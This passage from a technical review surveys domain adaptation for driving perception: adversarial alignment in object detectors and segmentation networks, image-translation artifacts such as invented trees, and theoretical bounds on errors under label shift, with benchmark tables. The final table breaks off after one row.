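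Measurements of the proposals support this explanation. For each true object in the KITTI-to-Cityscapes test, Chen and colleagues took the best-fitting of the top 300 proposals, then averaged the overlap (IoU) across objects. The average was 0.19 without adaptation, 0.29 with both discriminators, and 0.30 after adding the consistency loss. Even after adaptation, many of the "instances" the discriminator compared must therefore have been mostly background. Among the 20,000 most confident detections, the detector with instance-level alignment also mistook background for cars more often than the one with image-level alignment.

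These results date from 2018 and use VGG16, a backbone designed in 2014, and the size of the gain has varied in later comparisons. Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2018), in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection*, implemented the method themselves but left out the consistency loss because they saw no benefit from it. Their version raised the baseline only from 20.3 to 22.5 in fog, and on SIM10K it scored 34.2, slightly below the 34.6 of a detector trained only on source data. He, Li and Guo (2025), in *Differential Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, list fog scores of 26.9 without adaptation and 32.0 with it, a gain of 5.1 points compared with the original 8.8. Kay and colleagues later re-tested detectors of this kind against stronger baselines.

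### Matching textures without matching scenes

Saito and colleagues argue against aligning the features of whole scenes. If source images each show one large object and target images each show several small ones, their scene-level features should differ, and forcing them to match removes information the detector needs. Matching textures and colours is safer, because changing them does not turn one class into another.

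Their detector therefore aligns the two kinds of features with different strength. For local features, a discriminator works on an early layer and sees one position at a time, so it can judge little more than texture and colour. Its alignment is strict. For global features, a discriminator looks at the whole image through a focal loss:

−(1 − p)^γ·log p, with γ = 5

where p is the probability it gives to the correct domain. An image that could belong to either domain has p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. An image that is obviously from the target, with p = 0.9, has a weight of 0.00001. The detector therefore aligns the images that already resemble the other domain and leaves the rest almost alone. Vanishing gradients, a defect in ordinary adversarial training, here serve a purpose.

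The table shows AP50 from Saito and colleagues' own runs. Plain global alignment uses the same discriminator with an ordinary loss. The combined version also passes a summary of each image from the discriminators to the detector's last layers, which stabilizes training.

| Model | Cityscapes → Foggy | SIM10K → Cityscapes, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 20.3 | 34.6 |
| Plain global alignment | 27.5 | 31.8 |
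| Weak global alignment | 29.1 | 36.4 |
| Weak global and strong local | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Oracle | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Plain global alignment helped in fog but hurt on game images. Every foggy image is a copy of a clear one, with the same cars in the same places, so matching whole scenes makes sense there. No fleet will have labelled clear-weather copies of its fog recordings, so this benchmark is unusually easy for alignment. The combined method closed 70 per cent of the gap to the oracle in fog but only 30 per cent on game images. Reducing γ to 3 raised the game-image score to 42.3.

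Strict alignment can also reduce accuracy on the source domain. In a non-driving test that adapted detectors from ordinary photographs to clip art, the source-only detector scored 77.5 on photographs. Plain global alignment lowered this to 73.6, and a re-implementation of Chen and colleagues' method lowered it to 66.4, while the weak version of global alignment kept it at about 77. In a vehicle, a similar loss would mean worse detection in clear weather in return for better detection in fog.

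Saito and colleagues left out instance-level alignment because it needs well-placed boxes, which a detector cannot reliably produce in a domain it has not learned. Adding it to weak global alignment lowered the game-image score from 36.4 to 35.8. Starting it too early may be part of the reason. *iFAN* (Zhuang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared different starting points on the same pair of datasets. Its detector scored 43.0 with image-level alignment alone, 42.1 when instance-level alignment began after 10,000 of the 70,000 training steps, and 46.1 when it began at step 30,000, after the boxes had become more reliable.

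### Discriminators at several levels

A single image-level discriminator at the end of the backbone can miss differences that are easier to see in earlier layers, so later designs place discriminators at several depths. Zhuang and colleagues tried four layers of VGG16 one at a time and obtained between 38.3 and 41.8 on game images. The two earlier layers scored higher than the two later ones, and using all four together gave the 43.0 just mentioned. They conclude that texture, colour and lighting cause more of the shift than shape does, which agrees with the gain from strong local alignment.

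He and Zhang (2019), in *Multi-adversarial Faster-RCNN for Unrestricted Object Detection*, found a larger effect in fog. Their detector scored 30.9 with one image-level discriminator and 34.0 with three. Removing the instance-level discriminator lowered the latter score only to 33.6. When adapted from Cityscapes to KITTI, the full design scored 72.1, 8 points above the method of Chen and colleagues.

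He and Zhang also weight examples in the opposite direction from Saito and colleagues. They multiply each box's reversed gradient by p, the probability that the domain classifier assigns to the correct domain, so boxes far from the other domain count for more than they otherwise would. The two methods conflict less than this suggests, because the ordinary gradient is already proportional to 1 − p. The weighted gradient is therefore proportional to p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an ambiguous box (p = 0.5) and 0.09 for an obvious one (p = 0.9). Obvious boxes still have less influence than ambiguous ones, but the difference is smaller than without the weighting. The weighting added 0.6 points in fog, where the scenes match and obvious differences are mostly due to the fog itself.

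Object size is another source of mismatch. A distant car occupies fewer pixels than a near one and produces different features, so a discriminator that compares all sizes together may match a small target car with a small piece of a large source car. *Scale-Aware Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2018 method by building object scale into the adversarial training. He, Li and Guo list this version, known as SADA, at 44.0 in fog, compared with 32.0 for the original.

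### Keeping classes apart

Zhuang and colleagues warn that aligning features without regard to class can match a car in the source with a bus in the target. They therefore use one discriminator per class. Since target regions have no labels, they weight the discriminators for each region by the detector's own class probabilities. A vehicle in fog that the detector rates 0.7 car and 0.3 bus contributes mostly to the alignment of cars and partly to that of buses.

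In fog, this category-aware alignment scored 34.6, against 33.1 for an instance-level discriminator without classes. A further loss, which draws regions of the same class together across domains and separates different classes within a domain, brought the total to 35.3. The average hides an uneven result:

| Alignment | Person | Rider | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Car | Truck | Bus | Train | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
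| Image level only | 33.0 | 41.3 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 47.2 | 23.6 | 41.1 | 15.2 | 32.5 |
| With both class-based losses | 32.6 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 48.5 | 27.9 | 45.5 | 31.7 | 35.3 |

The train class alone accounts for three quarters of the gain in the mean. With the class-based losses, detection got slightly worse for people, riders, motorcycles and bicycles, the road users with the least protection, though some of these drops are small enough to be chance.

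Category-aware alignment also depends on the predictions it is meant to improve. If the detector mistakes a truck in fog for a bus, the alignment moves the truck's features towards those of source buses and reinforces the error. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Domain Adaptive Object Detection with Unified Multi-Granularity Alignment*, add that separate discriminators have difficulty learning features that distinguish the classes. They align single positions, regions and classes together, and use the detector's confident predictions as labels for class-level alignment.

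Background needs separate treatment for the same reason the classes do. *Deeply Aligned Adaptation for Cross-domain Object Detection* (2020) uses one instance-level discriminator for objects and another for background, so a proposal on an empty wall is no longer compared with proposals on cars.

A detector that matches classes correctly across domains may still place boxes poorly. Zhao and Wang (2022), in *Task-specific Inconsistency Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, observed that an adapted detector recognised more objects than the unadapted one but drew less accurate boxes around them. They suggest that features aligned for classification can harm localisation, because box coordinates are continuous and have no class boundaries. Their method adds several classifiers and box predictors and uses the disagreement among them to align the domains separately for each task. AP50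 is a poor measure of this fault because it counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 as fully correct.

### Giving some regions more weight

He, Li and Guo combine several of these ideas in a 2025 design that aligns regions to different degrees. They start from a detector in which a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the main network (the student), labels target images for the student. The design uses both image-level and instance-level discriminators.

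He and colleagues change instance-level alignment to account for uneven fog. A distant car needs much more alignment than a near one, but a standard discriminator treats both alike. They use the disagreement between teacher and student to estimate how strongly the domain affects each object. For each proposal, they average the squared differences between the two sets of class probabilities, then rescale the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the teacher gives a distant car 0.9 for car and 0.1 for background while the student gives 0.5 for each, the average before rescaling is 0.16. For a near car that the teacher rates 0.9 and the student 0.8, it is 0.01. They then multiply each proposal's adversarial loss by its rescaled value.

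At the image level, the fault is that road and sky count as much as the objects. He and colleagues split the feature map into foreground and background, using true boxes in the source and the teacher's boxes in the target. The image-level loss becomes

L_img = γ·L_foreground + (1 − γ)·L_background

where γ sets the share of the foreground and has no connection with the exponent in the focal loss. The teacher's boxes may have the wrong class or position, but together they still cover most of the objects.

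The detector reached 57.3 AP50 on the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, against 52.1 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Adapted from SIM10K to Cityscapes, it scored 69.7 on cars, where the previous best was 65.5. He and colleagues left Kay and colleagues' detectors, which had different pre-training, out of the comparison.

The new weighting contributes only 3.4 points of the final score of 57.3, slightly less than the 3.9 points from stronger image augmentation. The teacher–student detector with equal alignment scored 50.0, and the augmentation raised this to 53.9. With augmentation, weighting instances alone gave 56.2, weighting the foreground alone gave 55.2, and using both gave 57.3.

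The background also matters. With both modules, He and colleagues obtained 55.1 when the image-level loss covered only background, 55.6 when it covered only foreground and 57.3 at γ = 0.8. An equal split gave 55.9, no better than not splitting the feature map. The benefit of splitting therefore depends on choosing γ well, which is hard without target labels.

Weighting by disagreement can also miss places where alignment is needed. The teacher is an average of past versions of the student, so both can make the same mistake. If both classify a pedestrian in dense fog as background, their predictions agree and the pedestrian receives almost no weight.

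## From game images to real streets: aligning segmentation networks

Segmentation could gain even more from simulated training data than detection does, because it needs a label for every pixel. Games can supply these labels with little manual work. Richter and colleagues added GTA5 images to the training data for CamVid, another set of real street scenes. A network trained on the game images and a third of the real images scored 65.2 mIoU, while one trained on all the real images alone scored 65.0.

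Unsupervised adaptation uses no labels from the real images. The standard test takes GTA5 as the source and Cityscapes as the target, and measures mIoU over 19 classes on 500 Cityscapes photographs kept out of training. The methods described here date from 2016 to 2018. Later ones, especially those based on self-training, scored much higher.

### What differs between the game and the street

The most visible difference is colour. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) note in *CyCADA* that GTA5 images are much more vivid than Cityscapes photographs, and that roads look rough and blemished in the game but fairly uniform in the photographs. Lighting, contrast and camera effects also differ. Real photographs can contain sensor noise, and Richter and colleagues captured the game frames without the lens distortion that the game normally adds.

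The scenes also differ. The game's city is modelled on Los Angeles, while most Cityscapes photographs come from Germany. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, mapped where each class tends to appear in the image. The top of the image is more likely to show sky in GTA5 and trees in Cityscapes. Cityscapes images often have a star logo at the bottom, on the hood of the recording car. Class frequencies also differ, with trains and bicycles rare in GTA5.

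Adaptation should remove differences in appearance and preserve differences in content. A domain discriminator cannot separate the two, since either helps it identify the domain.

Much of the shift in appearance is simple enough to correct without adversarial training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their mean and variance in the training data. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Adaptation Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, replaced the means and variances from the game with those from Cityscapes and changed nothing else. This raised the score from 29.2 to 35.5, more than a third of the gain from their complete method (FCAN).

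### Intermediate features, with limits on class size

The first adaptation method for segmentation networks came from Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *FCNs in the Wild*. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_seg + L_da + L_mi

L_seg is the ordinary label loss on source images, L_da aligns the features, and L_mi adapts the individual classes on target images.

For L_da, a discriminator predicts the domain of each position in the last feature map before the classifier. The features at each position describe the image region from which the classifier predicts that position's label, so the discriminator and classifier use the same information. Whole-image features would discard too much of it. FCAN's later tests support this choice. With the same backbone, a region-level discriminator scored 42.0, while two methods with image-level discriminators scored 37.6 and 38.3.

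The feature extractor minimises the average of the domain loss and the same loss with the domain labels swapped. If the discriminator gives a region the probability p of coming from the source, this average is

−½·log p − ½·log(1 − p)

The extractor's loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so training the extractor pushes the discriminator toward giving both domains equal probability, not toward choosing the wrong one. Making source features look like target features and vice versa would not reduce the loss.

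L_mi rests on the observation that classes take up similar shares of the image in most street scenes. For each class, Hoffman and colleagues measured these shares over the source images that contain it. Suppose road covers 35 per cent of such an image on average, less than 20 per cent in the lowest tenth of images and more than 50 per cent in the highest tenth. Training on a target photograph then takes three steps:

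1. The network labels the photograph. If road covers more than a tenth of the lower limit, here 2 per cent of the pixels, the method treats road as present.
2. The method looks for a labelling in which road covers between 35 and 50 per cent. It tolerates smaller shares but not larger ones.
3. The network trains on this labelling. Large classes such as road count for only a tenth of their normal weight, so that they do not drown out the small ones.

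Feature alignment raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, and the size limits raised it to 27.1. Road improved from 31.9 to 70.4, which accounts for a third of the total gain. Poles fell from 16.0 to 10.9, and trains and bicycles scored zero before and after. The size limits do not help with a class that the network never predicts on target images, because the first step then treats it as absent. They also apply the game's class proportions to real streets, even where the two differ.

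### The predicted label map

In *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018) moved the discriminator to the network's output, a method known as AdaptSegNet. They argue that segmentation features are hard to align because they encode appearance, shape and context in a high-dimensional space. The output has only 19 numbers per pixel, one probability for each class, but it still contains the layout of the scene. Streets in the game and in Germany may look different, but the correct label maps for both have road at the bottom, cars on the road and buildings at the sides.

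The loss is

L = L_seg(source) + λ·L_adv(target), with L_adv = −Σ log D(P_t)

where P_t is the predicted label map of a target image, D is the discriminator's probability that a patch of the map comes from the source, and the sum runs over all positions. As in ADDA, the network trains on inverted domain labels. If it predicts specks of wall in the middle of a real road, the discriminator can recognise the map as a target map, because such specks are rare in its predictions for game images. Training then pushes the network towards a cleaner map. The same pressure could work against a correct but unusual map, for example one with a truck lying across the road.

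Tsai and colleagues compared the two places for the discriminator on the same ResNet-101 network, which scored 36.6 without adaptation. They varied the weight λ:

| λ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | 35.3 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Label-map alignment | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

Label-map alignment helped at all four settings, while feature alignment helped at only one and did worse than no adaptation at the other three. A team without target labels would have had no direct way to find that one setting, so label-map alignment's ability to work across settings matters more in practice than the 2-point gap between the best scores.

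The early layers are far from the output, so a gradient from the output may adapt them poorly. Adding a second label map, predicted from an earlier layer and with its own discriminator, raised the score from 41.4 to 42.4. Replacing the discriminator's logarithmic loss with a squared error raised the single-map version's score to 44.1.

Better source images helped more than any of these changes. A network trained on Synscapes, a photorealistic synthetic dataset, scored 45.3 without alignment and 53.1 with it.

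### The map of uncertainty

A network trained on game images is usually sure of its predictions on other game images, except along the edges of objects. On real photographs it is unsure over large areas. Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *ADVENT*, used this difference for adaptation. They measure uncertainty at each pixel by the entropy of the class probabilities p_c, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

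E = −(1 / log 19)·Σ p_c·log p_c

A pixel with a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for sidewalk has an entropy of 0.11. The entropy rises to 0.24 if the two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, and to 1 if all 19 classes are equally likely.

MinEnt, the simpler of the two methods, has no discriminator and adds the entropy of the network's predictions on all target pixels to the loss. This makes the network more confident, whether or not the predictions are right. If the entropy term has too much weight, the network becomes strongly biased towards a few classes.

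MinEnt treats each pixel separately and ignores the layout of the scene. The second method, AdvEnt, therefore gives a discriminator a map with 19 values per pixel, one for each class. Each value is −p_c·log p_c, the class's contribution to the pixel's entropy. It is close to zero when the probability p_c is near 0 or 1, so the map shows where the network is uncertain and between which classes. The segmentation network learns to produce maps for real photographs that resemble those for game images, which also lowers the entropy of its predictions on the photographs.

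With ResNet-101, MinEnt scored 42.3 and AdvEnt 43.8, while AdaptSegNet scored 42.2 when Vu and colleagues retrained it. MinEnt, which has no discriminator, matched AdaptSegNet, which aligns the label maps adversarially. The discriminator in AdvEnt added 1.5 points with ResNet-101 and 3.3 points with the smaller VGG-16. Vu and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101 is large enough to learn the typical layout from the game images alone, so it has less need of a discriminator to enforce that layout. Averaging the predictions of MinEnt and AdvEnt gave 45.5.

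### The image itself

CyCADA, the 2017 method of Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, changes the training images before it aligns any features. A translator network redraws each game image in the style of Cityscapes, and the segmentation network trains on the result with the original labels. Hoffman and colleagues translate the images first because aligning features in the late layers can miss low-level differences that matter for segmentation, and can match the features of target cars with those of source bicycles. Translated images also let researchers check the adaptation by eye, which feature alignment does not.

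The full loss adds up six terms:

- a label loss on the translated source images
- an adversarial loss that makes translated game images look like real photographs to a discriminator
- the same loss for a second translator, which turns photographs into game images
- an adversarial loss on the features of the segmentation network
- a cycle loss, which penalises any difference between an image and the result of translating it to the other domain and back
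- a semantic loss, which requires a fixed classifier trained on the source to give an image the same labels before and after translation

If G translates a source image x into the target style and F translates it back, the cycle loss is the sum of |F(G(x)) − x| over all pixels. This loss prevents G from producing a realistic photograph unrelated to x, but it does not ensure that the content stays the same. When Hoffman and colleagues translated house numbers into handwritten digits without the semantic loss, some digits turned into different ones, yet F still restored the original images correctly.

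Hoffman and colleagues left the semantic loss out of the segmentation experiments because the extra network did not fit into memory. They also trained in stages, starting with the translators, then the segmentation network, and finally feature alignment. With DRN-26, a 26-layer residual network, the score was 21.7 without adaptation, 31.7 with feature alignment alone, 37.0 with translation alone and 39.5 with both.

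FCAN combines the same two ideas but translates images without a discriminator. It adjusts each game image until the correlations between its features, a measure of style, match the Cityscapes average, while other loss terms preserve its content. This translation added only 1.8 points to a network with aligned features.

### How much of the gap was closed

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes after training on GTA5. The last column gives the percentage of the gap between the source-only and oracle scores that adaptation closed. Vu and colleagues don't report a source-only score, so the ADVENT row for ResNet-101 uses the one Tsai and colleagues measured on a similar network. FCAN's oracle was trained on only 1,000 labelled images.

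| Method | Aligns | Backbone | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNs in the Wild | features | VGG-16 | 21.1 | 27.1 | 64.0 | 14 |
| CyCADA | image, features | VGG-16 | 17.9 | 35.4 | 60.3 | 41 |
| CyCADA | image, features | DRN-26 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 67.4 | 39 |
| AdaptSegNet | label map | VGG-16 | not given | 35.0 | 61.8 | – |
| AdaptSegNet | label maps | ResNet-101 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 65.1 | 20 |
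| ADVENT (AdvEnt) | entropy map | VGG-16 | not given | 36.1 | 61.8 | – |
| ADVENT (AdvEnt) | entropy map | ResNet-101 | 36.6 | 43.8 | 65.1 | 25 |
| FCAN | image, features | ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 68.1 | 45 |

Every method closed less than half of the gap. The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because they depend heavily on the starting point. CyCADA closed 41 per cent with VGG-16, but its adapted network scored lower than the unadapted ResNet-101 of Tsai and colleagues. Even with ResNet-101, the source-only score was 36.6 in one paper and 29.2 in another, a larger difference than AdaptSegNet's gain. The number of unlabelled photographs used for adaptation also differed. Hoffman and colleagues used about 20,000 for CyCADA, while Tsai and colleagues and Vu and colleagues each used 2,975.

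The size of the improvement also depends on the score used. Hoffman and colleagues say CyCADA nearly closes the gap to the oracle in pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly. With VGG-16, pixel accuracy rose from 54.0 to 83.6 per cent, against 93.1 for the oracle, which closes 76 per cent of the gap. Large surfaces such as road and buildings dominate this score.

A small labelling effort would have matched the best of these methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 50 labelled Cityscapes images, without any game images, and it scored 47.6, one point more than FCAN. At 90 minutes an image, the labelling took about 75 hours. Adaptation still helped when combined with the same 50 labels, raising the score to 56.5, but with 1,000 labels the benefit shrank to about one point.

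### Which classes gained

The next table shows IoU for eight classes before and after adaptation for AdaptSegNet (ResNet-101, two label maps) and CyCADA (DRN-26). The last column shows CyCADA's oracle.

| Class | AdaptSegNet before | After | CyCADA before | After | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 75.8 | 86.5 | 42.7 | 79.1 | 97.3 |
| Sky | 70.3 | 75.6 | 36.8 | 69.0 | 93.0 |
| Car | 49.9 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 92.2 |
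| Sidewalk | 16.8 | 36.0 | 26.3 | 33.1 | 79.8 |
| Person | 53.8 | 58.5 | 49.3 | 62.8 | 78.2 |
| Traffic sign | 20.1 | 14.8 | 6.9 | 31.8 | 73.3 |
| Bicycle | 36.0 | 28.1 | 1.4 | 20.4 | 73.6 |
| Train | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.6 |

Both methods improved accuracy on road and sky, which are large and appear in the same part of almost every image. Road, sidewalk and car together account for about half of AdaptSegNet's net gain, but the method lost accuracy on traffic signs, bicycles, trains and poles. Tsai and colleagues explain that small objects such as poles and signs easily merge with the background.

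Hoffman and colleagues attribute the weak results for trains and bicycles to their rarity in GTA5. Rarity can't fully explain the bicycle result, because the unadapted ResNet-101, trained on the same game images, reached an IoU of 36.0 on bicycles, and alignment lowered it to 28.1.

The discriminator's loss is a more likely cause of that drop. It counts every position equally, so a sky that fills 100 positions has fifty times the influence of a bicycle that fills two. In a few example photographs from Zhang and colleagues, the network segmented the sky well and the bicycles poorly. The discriminator misclassified patches of that sky as source images but still classified the bicycles correctly as target.

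CyCADA's intermediate results show a similar pattern. Translation alone raised the bicycle score from 1.4 to 28.7. Adding feature alignment then raised the road score from 63.7 to 79.1 but lowered the bicycle score to 20.4. Translation can help small objects because each one keeps its own label, whereas feature alignment favours classes that cover more of the image. With VGG-16, however, the bicycle score stayed at zero throughout.

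Scores for the rarest classes are also erratic. AdvEnt reached 18.9 for trains with VGG-16 but only 1.5 with the stronger ResNet-101. A swing of this size changes the mean over 19 classes by almost one point, which is more than the difference between some of the methods.

Class structure remained a problem after these early designs. In *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise global adversarial alignment for failing to keep the classes apart, and propose losses that group each class's features together and separate them from those of other classes.

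### How image translation invents and erases objects

CyCADA's translated images often have a hood ornament that the game images lack. Hoffman and colleagues thought this was amusing and probably irrelevant to segmentation. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun showed that it is part of a wider problem, in which image translation models also add trees to the sky.

They trace the fault to the difference in layout. An image with something like foliage at the top is more likely to come from Cityscapes, and the discriminator learns this. The translator can then make a game image look more real by drawing trees in its sky. The cycle loss does not prevent this as long as the second translator can turn the trees back into sky. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) makes the more general point that when class frequencies differ between the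 two domains, the translator can match the target's statistics, as its loss requires, only by turning some content into other content.

For segmentation, this corrupts the training labels. The translated image keeps the label map of the original, so the network is trained on trees labelled "sky". If a translator redrew a pole as a pedestrian, the network would learn to label pedestrians as poles. CyCADA's semantic loss is meant to prevent such changes, but it relies on a fixed classifier trained only on source images, which may be unreliable on translated ones.

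Translation can also give the wrong appearance to surfaces already in the scene. When Hoffman and colleagues turned simulated autumn scenes into winter ones, the translator put snow on the sidewalks but not on the roads, although the simulator's own winter scenes have snow on both.

The usual measures of image quality do not reliably reveal these faults. A common one, the kernel inception distance, is the maximum mean discrepancy between the features of translated and real images. It was 41.4 for the original game images, 12.3 for CyCADA's and 11.0 for those of Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun, so CyCADA looks almost as good despite its invented objects. The distance falls when a translator matches the content of the real images as well as their style. If the game has more sky than the real images, a faithful translation should keep some distance from them.

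Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun reduced the translator's tendency to add false trees and hood ornaments by changing what the discriminator compares. The discriminator receives patches covering about 7 per cent of the image, rather than crops covering 30 to 50 per cent, and each game patch is paired with real patches of similar content. It then compares sky mostly with sky, so adding trees no longer helps the translator fool it. The translator also receives the game engine's data on geometry, materials and lighting. *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) reports that this method avoids the false trees and hood ornaments but tends to remove palm trees and add unnatural lighting to cars in dark scenes. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which applies the method to the driving simulator CARLA, still warns of visual artifacts where the simulated and real datasets contain different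 objects.

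## What matching features cannot guarantee

Feature alignment can fail as seriously as image translation, but its errors are harder to see than a tree that translation has drawn into the sky. Adversarial training aims for low error on the source domain and for features with the same distribution in both domains. Zhao and colleagues showed that a network can achieve both perfectly and still mislabel every target input.

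### A perfect match with the wrong labels

In their example, the input is a single number x and the label is 0 or 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 in the upper half of the source range and in the lower half of the target range. A simple rule that assigns 1 if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is therefore correct in both domains.

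Now suppose the feature extractor moves the source up by 1 and the target down by 1:

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x | even between −1 and 0 | even between 1 and 2 |
| Label is 1 when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
| Features z = g(x) | even between 0 and 1 | even between 0 and 1 |
| Label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |

The two sets of features have exactly the same distribution, so no discriminator can separate them. Their labels, however, are reversed. The source input −0.2 has label 1, the target input 1.8 has label 0, and both have the feature 0.8. Whatever a classifier answers at 0.8, it is wrong in exactly one domain. The same holds at every other feature value, so for every classifier h

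ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

A classifier that makes no source errors gets every target input wrong, and each improvement on the source makes the target worse.

The three-term bound still holds, because the alignment has raised C, the lowest joint error, from 0 to 1. C is 0 on the raw inputs because the interval rule is perfect in both domains. On the shifted features, the bound limits the target error to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which an error rate can never exceed anyway.

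A different alignment would have worked. If the extractor mirrors the target range, with g(x) = 2 − x for x > 0, the target features again fill the range from 0 to 1, but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in both domains. Both extractors give zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective has the same value for each and does not favor the correct one.

### Why more unlabelled data do not help

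Suppose the true target labels were reversed, with label 1 above 3/2. The shift would then be right and the mirror image wrong. The labelled source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs would be unchanged, so a method that chose correctly in one case would fail completely in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that if two labelling rules agree on the source and are opposite elsewhere, no learner trained only on the source can guarantee a low target error under both. Unlabelled target data don't help here, because the inputs are identical under both rules.

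*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the extractor only has to choose between two features. Each input is a point in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. Source points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points lie in the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. On the target, a classifier that uses the second coordinate makes no errors, but one that uses the first is always wrong because that coordinate's relation to the label has reversed.

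Suppose pedestrians are mostly darker than the road in daylight and mostly lighter than it in headlights. A network that relied on this contrast could do well by day but confuse pedestrians with background at night, even after alignment had given the contrast the same distribution in day and night images.

Such errors can be larger in some problems than in others. Under covariate shift, even with unlimited data, a learner can know only the two input distributions and the correct labels of inputs that occur in the source. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measure the remaining uncertainty about the target labels and prove that it sets a minimum error for every learner. In the one-dimensional example, if the two target rules are equally likely, each target label is equally likely to be either class, so no method can expect an error below 50 per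 cent. Their analysis averages over the problems a learner might face, so rare worst cases have little effect on the result. To apply it to fog, a team would have to specify the probability of each possible relation between foggy images and labels.

### When a class is more common in the target

In both constructed examples, the classes are equally common in the two domains. If their frequencies differ, matching the features perfectly makes errors unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues prove that

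ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

where Y_S and Y_T are the label distributions of the two domains and Z_S and Z_T their feature distributions. The result applies when the labels differ by at least as much as the features. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is the square root of

D_JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

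where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2.

The proof goes from the true source labels to the true target labels in three steps:

1. From the true source labels to the predicted ones, the distance is at most √ε_S.
2. From the source predictions to the target predictions, it is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). The classifier computes its predictions from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart.
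3. From the predicted target labels to the true ones, it is at most √ε_T.

The distance between the two label distributions is at most the sum of these steps. Since √ε_S + √ε_T ≤ √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose a network decides whether a frame contains a pedestrian, and pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of source frames and 40 per cent of target frames. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these label distributions is 0.091, and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.302. If the features are perfectly aligned, the source and target error rates must add up to at least ½ × 0.302², or about 0.046.

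Simple counting gives a much higher figure. Pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of source frames and 40 per cent of target frames. If the feature distributions are identical, the network must report pedestrians in the same share of frames, r, in both domains. Its source error is then at least |r − 0.10| and its target error at least |r − 0.40|, so the two errors sum to at least 0.30. If the network is perfect on the source, r is 10 per cent, and it misses at least three quarters of the target frames with pedestrians. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove this result for any pair of class frequencies.

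Imperfect alignment can lower the minimum sum of errors. If the remaining difference in features allows the two predicted rates to differ by 10 percentage points, the minimum falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Closer alignment can therefore increase the errors when the class frequencies differ.

The bound applies only to the sum of the source and target errors. In principle, the network could report pedestrians in 40 per cent of all frames and make no errors except false alarms on the source, but the label loss penalises those errors. The bound is also zero whenever the label frequencies match across the two domains, so equal class frequencies are no evidence that alignment is safe. Zhao and colleagues note that the bound is zero for their own counterexample, where the errors sum to 1.

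Foggy Cityscapes cannot reveal errors caused by label shift, because its class frequencies barely differ from those of Cityscapes. Moving from KITTI to Cityscapes is a better test, since Cityscapes has almost nine times as many people per image.

The limit remains even when the discriminator also receives the network's predictions. Conditional domain adversarial networks (CDAN) multiply the features by the predicted class probabilities before passing them to the discriminator, which encourages alignment within classes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the lower bound to CDAN and to any number of classes.

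### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. Ordinary overtraining might explain part of this, but a further experiment makes label shift a more likely cause. When they removed 70 per cent of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, making its digit frequencies differ more from those of USPS, the effect became stronger.

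Without target labels, a team cannot tell when target accuracy begins to decline. Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed the same decline and, to be fair to DANN, reported each method's best test accuracy at any point in training.

Wu and colleagues tested larger shifts. They trained on all ten digits in equal numbers and used either all ten or only five as the target. Accuracies are in per cent.

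| Source → target | Digits in the target | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
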